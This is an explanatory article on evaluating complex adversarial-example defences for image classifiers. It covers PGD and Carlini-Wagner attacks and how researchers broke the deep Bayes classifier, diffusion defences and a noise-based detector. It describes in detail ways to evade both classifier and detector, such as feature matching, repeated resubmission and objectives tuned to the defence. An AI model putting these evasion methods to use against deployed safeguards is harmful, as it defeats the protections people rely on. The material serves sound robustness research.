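# Evaluating adversarial defences that combine several networks, loss terms, randomness and a detector

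## Adversarial examples, the standard attacks, and what makes a defence complex

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. The usual setting is image classification, where a neural network assigns a label to a picture. An attacker can change the pixels of a cat photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the network labels it "truck" instead of "cat". Researchers described this effect in neural networks in 2013. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made a standard image network misclassify a picture by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

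Some defences against adversarial examples train a single network with a new procedure. Others run several networks, add up several scores, draw random numbers and then reject inputs that look unusual. Standard attacks often fail against these combined systems even when the systems are not robust, so published robustness figures can be far too high. Measuring their robustness requires an attack designed for the specific defence.

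### Threat models

Testing a claim of robustness requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the specific wrong label the attacker chose in advance, such as "truck".

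Capability means how much of the input the attacker may change, and a norm measures the size of the change. The $\ell_0$ norm counts the changed pixels, the $\ell_2$ norm gives the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm gives the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255 under $\ell_\infty$. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each of them by up to 8. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models at that budget on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the leaderboard uses 4/255.

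Real attackers don't have to keep their changes within a norm bound. Carlini, Athalye and their co-authors acknowledge this but still defend using such bounds, arguing that a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. That seems right, so a good result under these bounds is a minimum requirement for a defence.

A white-box attacker knows the model's structure, its weights and how the defence works. This matches long-standing practice in cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle requires a system to stay secure even if everything about it is public except a small, replaceable secret. If a defence draws fresh random numbers for each input, the attacker knows the distribution they come from but not the numbers themselves.

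### Logits, losses and detectors

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called the logits, $z(x)_1, \dots, z(x)_K$. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 5, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and truck become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

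Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. For the cat above, it is about 0.07. If the probability of "cat" fell to 0.01, the loss would be 4.6. Training changes the weights to lower this loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss, and how steeply.

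Some defences add a detector, which scores each input and rejects it if the score passes a threshold. The defender usually sets the threshold by fixing the false positive rate, the share of ordinary inputs that the detector wrongly rejects. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more ordinary inputs, so a detection rate is meaningless without the false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a pair of detectors on CIFAR-10 and had to accept a 40% false positive rate to catch 70% of attacks.

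### PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Most evaluations start from one of two attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for projected gradient descent, or PGD, which works inside a fixed budget. It starts at a random point in $B$, the set of all images within distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$, and repeats the step

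$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy, $y$ is the true label and $\alpha$ is the step size. This version is for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly $\alpha$. The projection $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ then moves any value outside the budget back to its boundary. After ten to several thousand steps, the attacker checks whether the model misclassifies the image. PGD searches for the highest loss within the budget, regardless of the size of the change.

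The Carlini-Wagner attack, or CW, comes from the 2016 paper and turns the problem round: it seeks the smallest change that causes an error. For a target class $t$ it solves

$$\text{minimise}_{\delta} \;\; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z(x')_i - z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $x+\delta$ must remain a valid image. The first term is the size of the change. The second compares the target's logit with the best of the rest. It is positive while some other class leads and reaches zero when the target draws level. The number $\kappa$ sets how far ahead the target must get before the loss stops falling; at $\kappa = 0$ it is enough to tip the image just over the boundary. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between the two terms. If $c$ is too small, the image hardly moves and keeps its label. If it is too large, the image travels much further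 than it needed to. The attack therefore runs a binary search for the smallest $c$ that still produces an error.

In both attacks the loss is an attack objective, a function that stands in for the attacker's actual goal of a wrong label. The attacker can choose this function, and the choice matters even against an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for the second term of CW and found that the quality of the resulting attacks differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, which earlier papers had mostly recommended.

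### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

Evaluators report robust accuracy, the share of the test set that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) defines it, covers only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. A model with 90% accuracy on clean images and a 50% attack success rate therefore has a robust accuracy of 45%.

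A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack proves very little, because it may have missed one that exists. True robustness therefore cannot exceed measured robust accuracy, and it can be far lower. Defensive distillation, an early training method, cut the success rate of the attacks available at the time from 95% to 0.5%. The stronger attacks in the 2016 paper then succeeded against the same defence on every image.

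A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within a given radius of an input, so the radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest one. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that the radii for randomised smoothing, a well-known certified method, are typically smaller than changes nobody could see. For most defences, the only evidence of robustness is that attacks have failed, and Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in applying them. One common problem is gradient masking, in which gradients vanish or are misleading although adversarial examples exist nearby.

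There is still some reason to trust PGD. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. But their experiment used single networks with one loss and no random sampling or detector, so it is weak evidence about a defence that combines several networks, loss terms, randomness and a detector.

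### Three rounds of broken defences

In 2017 hardly any defence paper included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Authors ran existing attacks and, when these failed, reported the defence as robust. That year Carlini and Wagner got past all ten published detectors they tested, using loss functions made for each. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, compared non-adaptive testing to repairing a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places by making it shift 14, which stops the old attack but makes the cipher no safer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of the nine defences they examined from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, relied on obfuscated gradients, their name for gradient masking that follows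 from the design of the defence. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. About a third of defences came with an adaptive test by 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, although most of the original papers had included adaptive attacks.

That study examined thirteen defences accepted at the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, taking only one where two rested on the same idea. It reported results for every defence initially selected, so the thirteen are not just the ones that broke, though they are not a random sample. For each defence, the researchers read the paper and the code, wrote down guesses about its weak points, and built an attack within its stated threat model. They then contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences,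 and twelve replied and confirmed the results.

In this study, circumventing a defence meant showing that its published accuracy under attack was too high, not necessarily reducing it to 0%. One defence, which blends each image with randomly chosen others, had scored about 57% under the adaptive attack in its own paper. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same model scored without blending. Another defence, a set of adversarially trained detectors that also served as the classifier, dropped from 55% to 37% and may well have some real robustness left. Tramèr and colleagues found no adaptive attack analysis in at least three of the thirteen papers. Even so, a good number of capable researchers had tried to break their own defence, failed, and overestimated its robustness.

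The successful attacks needed no new techniques. Most were plain gradient descent on a better objective, with help from known tools. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages gradients over many random draws of a randomised defence. Feature matching changes an input until a network's internal features resemble those of a real input from another class. The original evaluations had not carefully fitted their attacks to the defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool could do this. That conclusion now looks weaker than their others, because on *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark, the strongest ensemble of AI agents broke 37% of real research defences and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises.

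### Four features of a complex defence

The deep Bayes classifier, one of the thirteen defences, led Tramèr and colleagues to list four things that make a defence hard to evaluate: multiple models, several losses added together, randomness, and an extra detection step. A complex defence has several interacting parts of this kind, but not necessarily all four. The same researchers also called an ensemble complex, though it had no detector and no random sampling at test time.

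Each feature interferes with the attack differently. With multiple models, the gradient mixes the directions that would fool each network, and a step that fools one may not affect another. With summed losses, the term with the largest gradient has the most influence on the attack's direction, even if it has little to do with the final label. Randomness makes the gradient from any single draw a noisy estimate of the one the attacker needs, and an image that fools the defence once may fail on the next try. With a detector, the attacker needs an input that gets the wrong label and also looks normal. Pushing hard for the wrong label can make the input look less normal, since the detector may flag extreme confidence.

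A defence can be complex and still easy to understand. In the ensemble just mentioned, each network answers its own yes-or-no question about the image, and the defence returns the class whose code best matches the string of answers. That takes a minute to explain, but the defence is complex because it has many networks, each with a different task, and a step that merges them. Another of the thirteen came with a lot of theory and many proofs, but it classifies an image just by computing one feature vector and returning the class whose fixed reference point is nearest. An evaluator can skip most of that theory. The number of components between the input and the decision is a better guide to how much work an evaluation will take than the difficulty of the paper.

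Standard tests also tend not to cover complex defences. The scores on RobustBench come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune, and evaluators cannot run it directly on many defences that include a detector. Public leaderboards barred approaches with randomness or non-differentiable parts because they were too hard to evaluate, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). This rule is sensible for a leaderboard, but it means that anyone who proposes a complex defence has to build the attack themselves.

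## A worked case: the deep Bayes classifier

The deep Bayes classifier's developers and the researchers who broke it both published detailed figures, so readers can follow this complex defence from design to failure. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, reported that it withstood standard attacks much better than ordinary networks did. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues built attacks that got past both the classifier and its detector at least 90% of the time.

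Most image classifiers go straight from an image to class probabilities. A generative classifier instead has a model of what the images in each class look like. It estimates how probable the given image would be under each class, then applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}.$$

The deep Bayes classifier is appealing as a defence because of a conjecture that adversarial examples lie far from natural images. If that is right, a cat photograph altered to get the label "dog" is still very improbable as an image of a dog, and a classifier that computes this probability should resist the change or at least flag it. Older generative classifiers were too crude to test the idea on photographs. Naive Bayes, the best known, treats pixels as independent once the class is known, which is a very poor assumption for photographs. Li and colleagues used neural networks instead,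 hence the name "deep Bayes".

### How it labels one image

Li and colleagues built several versions, which make different assumptions about how images and labels arise. GBZ, the version that looked most robust, assumes that a hidden list of numbers, the latent vector $\eta$, gives rise to both:

$$p(x,y,\eta)=p(\eta)\,p(y\mid\eta)\,p(x\mid\eta).$$

GBZ is a form of variational autoencoder, a standard kind of generative model, and has three networks. An encoder turns an image and a candidate class into a distribution over latent vectors. An image decoder turns a latent vector back into an image, and a label decoder turns a latent vector into class scores.

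Tramèr and colleagues worked out the procedure from the released code, which they found more useful than the theory. To compute the logit for a candidate class $k$, the classifier does the following:

1. The encoder takes the image $x$ and the class $k$, and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of the latent vector.
2. The classifier draws 10 latent vectors $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_{10}$ from the normal distribution with those means and standard deviations.
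3. For each draw, the image decoder produces a reconstruction $x^*_i$ and the label decoder produces class scores $y^*_i$.
4. The classifier adds four terms to give each draw a score:

$$s_i = -\lVert x - x^*_i\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \mathrm{CE}(y^*_i, k) \;+\; \log p(\eta_i) \;-\; \log q(\eta_i \mid x, k).$$

5. It averages the ten draws into the logit for class $k$:

$$z(x)_k = \log\Big(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} e^{s_i}\Big).$$

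The first term of the score penalises a poor reconstruction of the image. The second, the cross-entropy between the decoded label and the candidate class, penalises latent vectors that decode to another class. The third is higher for latent vectors that are more probable under the model's overall distribution $p(\eta)$. The classifier draws latent vectors from the encoder's distribution $q$, which gives higher probability to those that suit this particular image, and the last term corrects for this by subtracting $\log q$.

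The classifier repeats this for every class, then applies softmax to the logits. With ten classes, classifying one image requires 100 latent vectors and 400 terms.

Because step 5 takes exponentials, the highest scores dominate the average. A draw that scores 5 higher than another counts about 148 times as much, so one draw that happens to score high can determine the logit. With only ten draws, the logits are noisy.

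This design was not accurate enough on CIFAR-10, where two of the fully generative versions classified fewer than half of the clean test images correctly. Li and colleagues therefore put part of VGG16, a standard image network that scores 93.59% on CIFAR-10 by itself, in front of the deep Bayes classifier. The encoder and the image decoder then work on features from one of VGG16's intermediate layers, $\phi(x)$, instead of on pixels. This brought clean accuracy to about 90%.

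### The detectors

Li and colleagues proposed three detectors. Marginal detection rejects an image if its overall probability $p(x)$ is too low. Logit detection rejects an image if the joint probability of the image and its predicted label is too low. Both use the generative model directly.

KL detection looks only at the final class probabilities. For each class $c$, the defender averages the probability vectors that the classifier gives to training images of that class. Call this average $\bar p_c$. When a new image gets the label $c$, the detector measures how far its probability vector $p(x)$ lies from the average, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

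$$D(\bar p_c \,\|\, p(x)) = \sum_j \bar p_{c,j} \log\frac{\bar p_{c,j}}{p(x)_j}.$$

Suppose there are two classes and the average vector for "frog" is (0.99, 0.01). An image with probabilities (0.98, 0.02) has a divergence of 0.003. One with (0.6, 0.4) has a divergence of 0.46, and the detector would probably reject it. In practice the detector mostly catches images that the classifier is unusually unsure about, although extreme confidence can also raise the divergence. Any classifier that outputs probabilities could use the same detector, so we can learn little about generative modelling from its success.

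For all three, Li and colleagues set the threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on clean training data.

### The original evaluation

Most of the tests used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10, a task easy enough for the fully generative versions.

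The tests used PGD and a close variant, the momentum iterative method (MIM), in which each step follows a running total of past gradients rather than only the latest one. Both attacks took 40 steps of size 0.01. The attacker could compute gradients through the classifier but did not know about the detector.

To check for gradient masking, Li and colleagues also ran transfer attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network to imitate the target, computes adversarial examples against the substitute, and tries them on the target. If the target's own gradients were misleading, the substitute's might work better. The accuracy of GBZ under each attack, at budgets of up to 0.3 for digits and 0.1 for aeroplanes and frogs, was:

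| Source of the gradients | Attack | Digits | Aeroplanes and frogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBZ itself | PGD | 30.8% | 65.6% |
| GBZ itself | MIM | 5.0% | 37.6% |
| Substitute trained on GBZ's probabilities | PGD | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Substitute trained on GBZ's probabilities | MIM | 40.9% | 75.7% |
| Substitute trained on GBZ's labels only | PGD | 66.8% | 79.5% |
| Substitute trained on GBZ's labels only | MIM | 59.9% | 78.4% |

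Another check was SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from changes in the logits instead of computing them. On 1,000 digits at a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 79.0% under SPSA and 29.7% under PGD. On aeroplanes and frogs at 0.05, it was 95.2% under SPSA and 83.9% under PGD.

Li and colleagues concluded that gradient masking was unlikely because attacks with the exact gradient did best. This result rules out only severe masking, since a poorly optimised white-box attack can still beat a weak transfer attack. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. SPSA is also less reliable here, because it depends on measuring small differences between logits that also vary at random.

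The first two rows of the table show that PGD left 30.8% accuracy on digits and MIM left 5.0%, although both attacks had the same budget, step size and number of steps. An attacker can use whichever works better, so the robust accuracy was at most 5.0%. The large gap suggests that PGD had not converged. Noise in the gradients is a likely cause, since MIM accumulates gradients over many steps, which averages out some of the noise.

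The ranking of the versions on digits also changed with the attack Li and colleagues ran. Under PGD, GBZ was far ahead of the other three generative versions, none of which kept more than 9% accuracy. Under MIM, two of those three did better than GBZ.

MIM was not reliably the better attack either. Against the CIFAR-10 version with VGG features, at a budget of 0.2, PGD reduced accuracy to 2.3% and MIM reduced it to 22.6%. The number of steps was also low. Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, so at a budget of 0.3 the attack could barely cross the allowed range once.

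Li and colleagues wrote that they did not expect these models to withstand all possible attacks, and they included an attack on the classifier and detector together.

### The joint attack

The joint attack appears in an appendix. It uses PGD to solve

$$\text{minimise}_{\delta}\;\; \sum_{i=1}^{10} \log p_i(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \lambda \max\big(0,\; D(x+\delta) - \tau\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $y$ is the true label. Each $p_i$ is the probability the classifier would give if it used only the $i$-th latent draw for each class, so the sum accounts for the random sampling. $D$ is now the score of whichever detector the attacker is trying to evade, and $\tau$ is its rejection threshold. The second term is zero if the image passes the detector. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attack favours evading the detector over changing the label.

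Li and colleagues tried four weights against GBZ with logit detection, on MNIST at a budget of 0.2:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Accuracy | Successful attacks detected | Images wrong and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

They did not calculate the last column, which is (100% − accuracy) × (1 − detection rate). With a weight of 1, for instance, the classifier got 28.8% of images wrong and the detector missed 77.6% of those, so 22% of all images were both misclassified and undetected. The calculation takes the detection rate as a share of successful attacks, as Li and colleagues define it. The rate cannot be a share of all images, because in the first row the 35.5% classified correctly and the 90.7% detected would add up to more than 100%.

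Li and colleagues saw a trade-off in the two middle columns. A higher weight lowered the detection rate but raised the accuracy, and no weight made both low. They inferred that an attacker "cannot break both the classifier and detector working in tandem".

The last column contradicts a strong reading of this, because at a weight of 1, more than one image in five fooled both parts. An attacker could also try all four weights on each image and keep whichever worked. That would succeed on between 22% and 53% of images, depending on how much the four sets of successes overlap.

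Even the trade-off may come from the attack rather than the defence. While the image still has its correct label, the logit detector's score measures how improbable the image and that label are together. Once the score passes the threshold, the second term rewards making the image more typical of its true class, while the first term rewards roughly the opposite. When the second term has a large weight, the attack rarely changes the label, and accuracy rises to 90.5%. An image elsewhere in the allowed range might still have a wrong label and a normal score. The sweep shows only that PGD on this weighted sum did not find one for most digits.

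PGD was also a poor choice of optimiser. With a weight of 0, the joint attack ignores the detector and should be a strong attack on the classifier, but it left accuracy at 35.5%. Plain MIM lowered it to 27.4% at the same budget, even without averaging over latent draws.

The results for the KL detector are even harder to interpret. With a weight of 0.1, the joint attack on MNIST had a KL detection rate of 91.5%, compared with 91.4% when the attack ignored the detector, so the extra term did not reduce detection. The detector may have been very hard to evade, the weight may have been too small, or the objective may have been too hard to optimise. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

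On aeroplanes and frogs, the joint attack did fool both the classifier and its detector. Against GBY, a sister version of GBZ, it left 29.2% accuracy, and logit detection caught only 1.8% of the successful attacks, so about 70% of images were misclassified and undetected. The KL detector would have caught 45.4% of the successes, and the budget of 0.1 is about three times the usual one for CIFAR-10. Even so, the result contradicts the claim, made in the same appendix, that an attack cannot beat both at once. Li and colleagues instead emphasised that GBY's accuracy was slightly higher than under the ordinary attack. They also found that varying the weight from 0.1 to 10,000 made almost no difference, and suspected that every run had found the same gap in the generative model.

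### The 2020 re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues started by guessing that the four terms in each score did not matter equally, so attacking one might be enough. They also guessed that an image that fooled the classifier would need only slight changes to its logits to fool the detector too. They attacked GBZ with KL detection, which they describe as the best-performing combination, at budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

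Running PGD for longer, or with more latent draws, did not help. Adding random noise to the image, and starting again whenever the label was still correct, reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 50% after a few thousand tries.

The noise they added had little to do with this. The scores varied so much from one run to the next that the classifier mislabelled even an untouched test image 5 to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong. Drawing more latent vectors would fix the problem but make every classification slower. Tramèr and colleagues regarded resubmitting an image as a trivial attack, and then looked for images that would fool the classifier consistently.

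They compared the four terms of the score between the true class and the other classes. Only the label term, $\mathrm{CE}(y^*_i, k)$, differed much. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a term with roughly the same value for every class has little effect on the label. The reconstruction term probably varied so little because of GBZ's structure. The image decoder never receives the candidate class, which can affect the reconstruction only through the encoder's latent vectors, and the reconstructions seem to have been about equally good whichever class the encoder was given. So the classifier's model of what images look like, which was meant to make it robust, had little influence on its decisions.

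Tramèr and colleagues then ran standard PGD to raise the label term for the true class, ignoring the other three terms. They used 100 latent draws instead of 10 to compute the attack, then tested the results on the original classifier with 10. Accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets. This was unsurprising on MNIST, since MIM had already reduced accuracy to 5.0% at that budget in the original paper. The drop was large on CIFAR-10, where Li and colleagues' PGD had left accuracy at 38.3% with a budget of 0.02 and 24.2% with 0.05, on either side of 8/255 (about 0.031).

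More surprisingly, the KL detector caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though the attack was not designed to evade it. It had caught about 91% in the original joint attack. A likely explanation is that a half-successful attack leaves the image between two classes, with its probability split, and the KL detector rejects such images. A stronger attack on the label produces a more ordinary probability vector.

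To deal with the remaining detections, Tramèr and colleagues first tried minimising the KL divergence directly. This took a lot of computation, because the divergence depends on the scores of all the classes, and it did not work. They then tried feature matching on the label decoder's output, which fooled the classifier and detector together 99% of the time on CIFAR-10.

They then noticed a still easier way to do it. On CIFAR-10, everything in the defence after VGG16 receives only the features $\phi(x)$. They took a real image $x_t$ from another class and looked for an altered image $x'$ within the budget that minimised

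$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x_t)\rVert_2^2.$$

If the features match closely, the encoder, both decoders, all four terms and the detector behave almost exactly as they would for $x_t$. The image therefore gets the label of $x_t$, and the detector is about as likely to flag it as $x_t$ itself. The attacker needs no gradients through the deep Bayes classifier. This attack succeeded every time. Li and colleagues had warned in their appendix that an attacker might be able to change an image's pixels slightly and bring its features close to those of a wrong class.

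The MNIST version has no VGG features to match. The attacks on it produced images that each fooled the classifier and detector with 90% probability. The remaining 10% may have been unavoidable, since the classifier also failed on about 10% of clean inputs. To check, Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the classifier always drew the same latent vectors, which did not affect its accuracy. They ran PGD on the label term again, tested the image against the detector after every step, and stopped as soon as the image passed. This attack succeeded on every input without a detector term in the objective.

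The 22% from the original sweep and this 100% are not directly comparable. The sweep used a budget of 0.2 and the re-evaluation used 0.3. Under ordinary PGD, that increase lowered GBZ's accuracy from 57.4% to 32.5%. The sweep was also run against a different detector, logit detection.

On MNIST, this leaves a gap in the re-evaluation. Marginal and logit detection had caught nearly all successful MIM attacks at a budget of 0.3, and Tramèr and colleagues did not test their attack against either. A digit classifier with all three detectors might have been harder to beat. The CIFAR-10 result is more general because marginal and logit detection there depend on the same VGG features, so matching those features should fool them as well.

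### Later generative classifiers

After 2020, researchers replaced the variational autoencoder with diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from them. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turned one into a classifier. They add noise to the image and ask the model to predict that noise, once for each candidate class. If $E_k(x)$ is the weighted average prediction error for class $k$ over many noise levels, then

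$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{-E_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{-E_k(x)}}.$$

The class that best helps the model predict the noise gets the highest probability. This defence is much easier to test than deep Bayes because it has one network and one kind of error, and its gradients hardly change from run to run, so standard attacks apply directly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it kept 35.94% accuracy, while three earlier generative classifiers kept 0%, 0% and 8.2% in the same tests. The idea therefore had some merit, although the best network in the comparison that used adversarial training (training on attacked images) kept about 71%.

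Chen and colleagues then added a step before classification. It changes each pixel by up to 8/255, over five gradient steps, to make the image more probable under the diffusion model. With this step, accuracy under attack rose to 75.67%, higher than that of any adversarially trained network they tested.

That figure is less reliable. An exact attack on the full defence needs second derivatives through all five steps, and Chen and colleagues ran out of memory beyond one. Their main attack therefore used an approximation called BPDA, which runs the steps normally but computes gradients as if they left the input unchanged. They justified this by testing a version of the defence with only one step, where the exact attack left 69.53% accuracy and the approximate one 69.92%. All these tests used 512 images.

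They also tried a weighted sum, similar to Li and colleagues' approach. It combined the loss for a wrong label with a term that makes the image look probable in advance, so that the extra step would leave it unchanged. They ran the attack with weights of 0, 1 and 10, and counted an image as broken if any of the three worked. Accuracy under attack was 77.54%, slightly higher than when the attack ignored the extra step. As with deep Bayes, this is weak evidence for the defence, because a poor attack objective would give the same result.

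In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) retested the extra step in front of an ordinary classifier. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 69.57% under the BPDA approximation and 40.55% under PGD with full gradients. Repeated submission lowered the figures further. This is good evidence that the approximation is inadequate for the extra step as people would use it, though it may have been adequate for one gradient step. Wang and colleagues did not attack the full diffusion classifier, so they give no corrected value for the 75.67%, which is probably too high.

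The reported accuracy of DiffPure, a related defence, also fell under later attacks. DiffPure uses a diffusion model to clean an image before an ordinary network classifies it, and its designers reported 71.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Later work reduced this to 51.13%, and *ADBM* (2024) then reduced it to 45.83% using PGD with full gradients and many random draws. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes the difficulty of such evaluations to randomness and the heavy computation needed for full gradients. In *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, Mei, Dong and Xu (2024) say that heavy computation limits testing of diffusion defences in general. They built a smaller diffusion classifier partly so that they could attack it properly.

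The best evidence for generative classifiers comes from proofs. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) adapts the diffusion classifier to work on noisy images and combines it with randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. On CIFAR-10, the paper certifies 82.2%, 70.7% and 54.5% of images at $\ell_2$ radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The only uncertainty is a small statistical error in counting the votes.

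However, the certified radii are small. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74, so the guarantees do not cover the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget. A radius of 0.75 covers changes of only up to about 3.5/255 per value. The plain diffusion classifier, without smoothing, has a much weaker guarantee, with an average certified radius of 0.156.

Generative classifiers have since done better than deep Bayes, but they have not replaced adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that competitive models on RobustBench still rely on adversarial training. The paper's method uses diffusion models only to help train an ordinary classifier, so it adds no computation when the classifier runs.

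## Why PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks fail against complex defences

PGD and CW can fail against a complex defence for several unrelated reasons, and fixing one may not fix another. Running PGD for longer helps if the attack stopped before it found a good solution, but not if a detector flags the images PGD produces. An evaluator therefore has to learn why an attack failed before trying to strengthen it.

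### A detector that adds noise

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposes a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. Roth et al. expected adversarial examples to be fragile because an attack finds a change that works for one exact set of pixel values. Noise should partly undo that change and move the logits back towards the true class, while leaving the logits of an ordinary photograph much the same.

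Suppose the classifier gives image $x$ the label $y$. For every other class $i$, the detector computes

$$D_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[(z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y) - (z(x)_i - z(x)_y)\big],$$

where $\delta$ is the noise and $\mathbb{E}_\delta$ is the average over many draws of it. This is how much class $i$ gains on the predicted class, on average, when the detector adds noise. The detector standardises the number for each pair of classes, using training images, and rejects the image if the result passes a threshold for any $i$.

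The detector's first results were very good. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 2.6%, but the detector caught 99.1% of the attacked images with a false positive rate of 0.2%. On a smaller network, it caught 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner attacks with a false positive rate of 4.8%.

Roth and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack using PGD. Each step averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the wrong label would survive the noise. The detector still caught 71.4% of these images, with a false positive rate of 4.5%. They tried computing gradients through the detector as well, but averaging worked better.

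### Why averaging over noise was not enough

Tramèr and colleagues found the problem by rearranging the statistic into two parts:

$$D_i(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}.$$

The term $s_2$ is the predicted class's lead over class $i$ without noise, so it measures confidence. The term $s_1$ is minus the average lead with noise, so it is high when the label is unstable. Their sum is the part of the lead that noise removes. Some invented numbers show what happens when $i$ is the true class of an attacked image:

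| Image | Lead without noise ($s_2$) | Average lead with noise | $s_1$ | $s_1+s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 10 | 9 | −9 | 1 |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | −25 | 15 |
| CW | 0.5 | −6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 45 | 36 | −36 | 9 |

The detector catches PGD and CW for opposite reasons. PGD maximises the loss, so it keeps increasing the wrong class's lead long after the label has changed, which makes $s_2$ abnormally large. CW searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, which leaves the image just over the decision boundary. Its $s_2$ is close to zero, but noise easily pushes the image back to its true class, so $s_1$ is large.

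Other evidence fits this account. Roth and colleagues found that their PGD images lay further from the nearest decision boundary than natural images did, at an average $\ell_2$ distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, but left out FAB, one of its four attacks, when they tested randomised defences. FAB minimises the size of the change, as CW does, and they expected even slight randomness to undo its results.

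Averaging the loss over noise favours a large lead on the noisy copies, which lowers $s_1$. But the averaged loss does not limit the lead without noise, which usually rises with the lead on the noisy copies. So $s_2$ stays abnormally large, and the sum can still exceed the threshold.

An attacker instead needs an image with about the same confidence and stability as an ordinary one. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

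$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t)\rVert_2^2.$$

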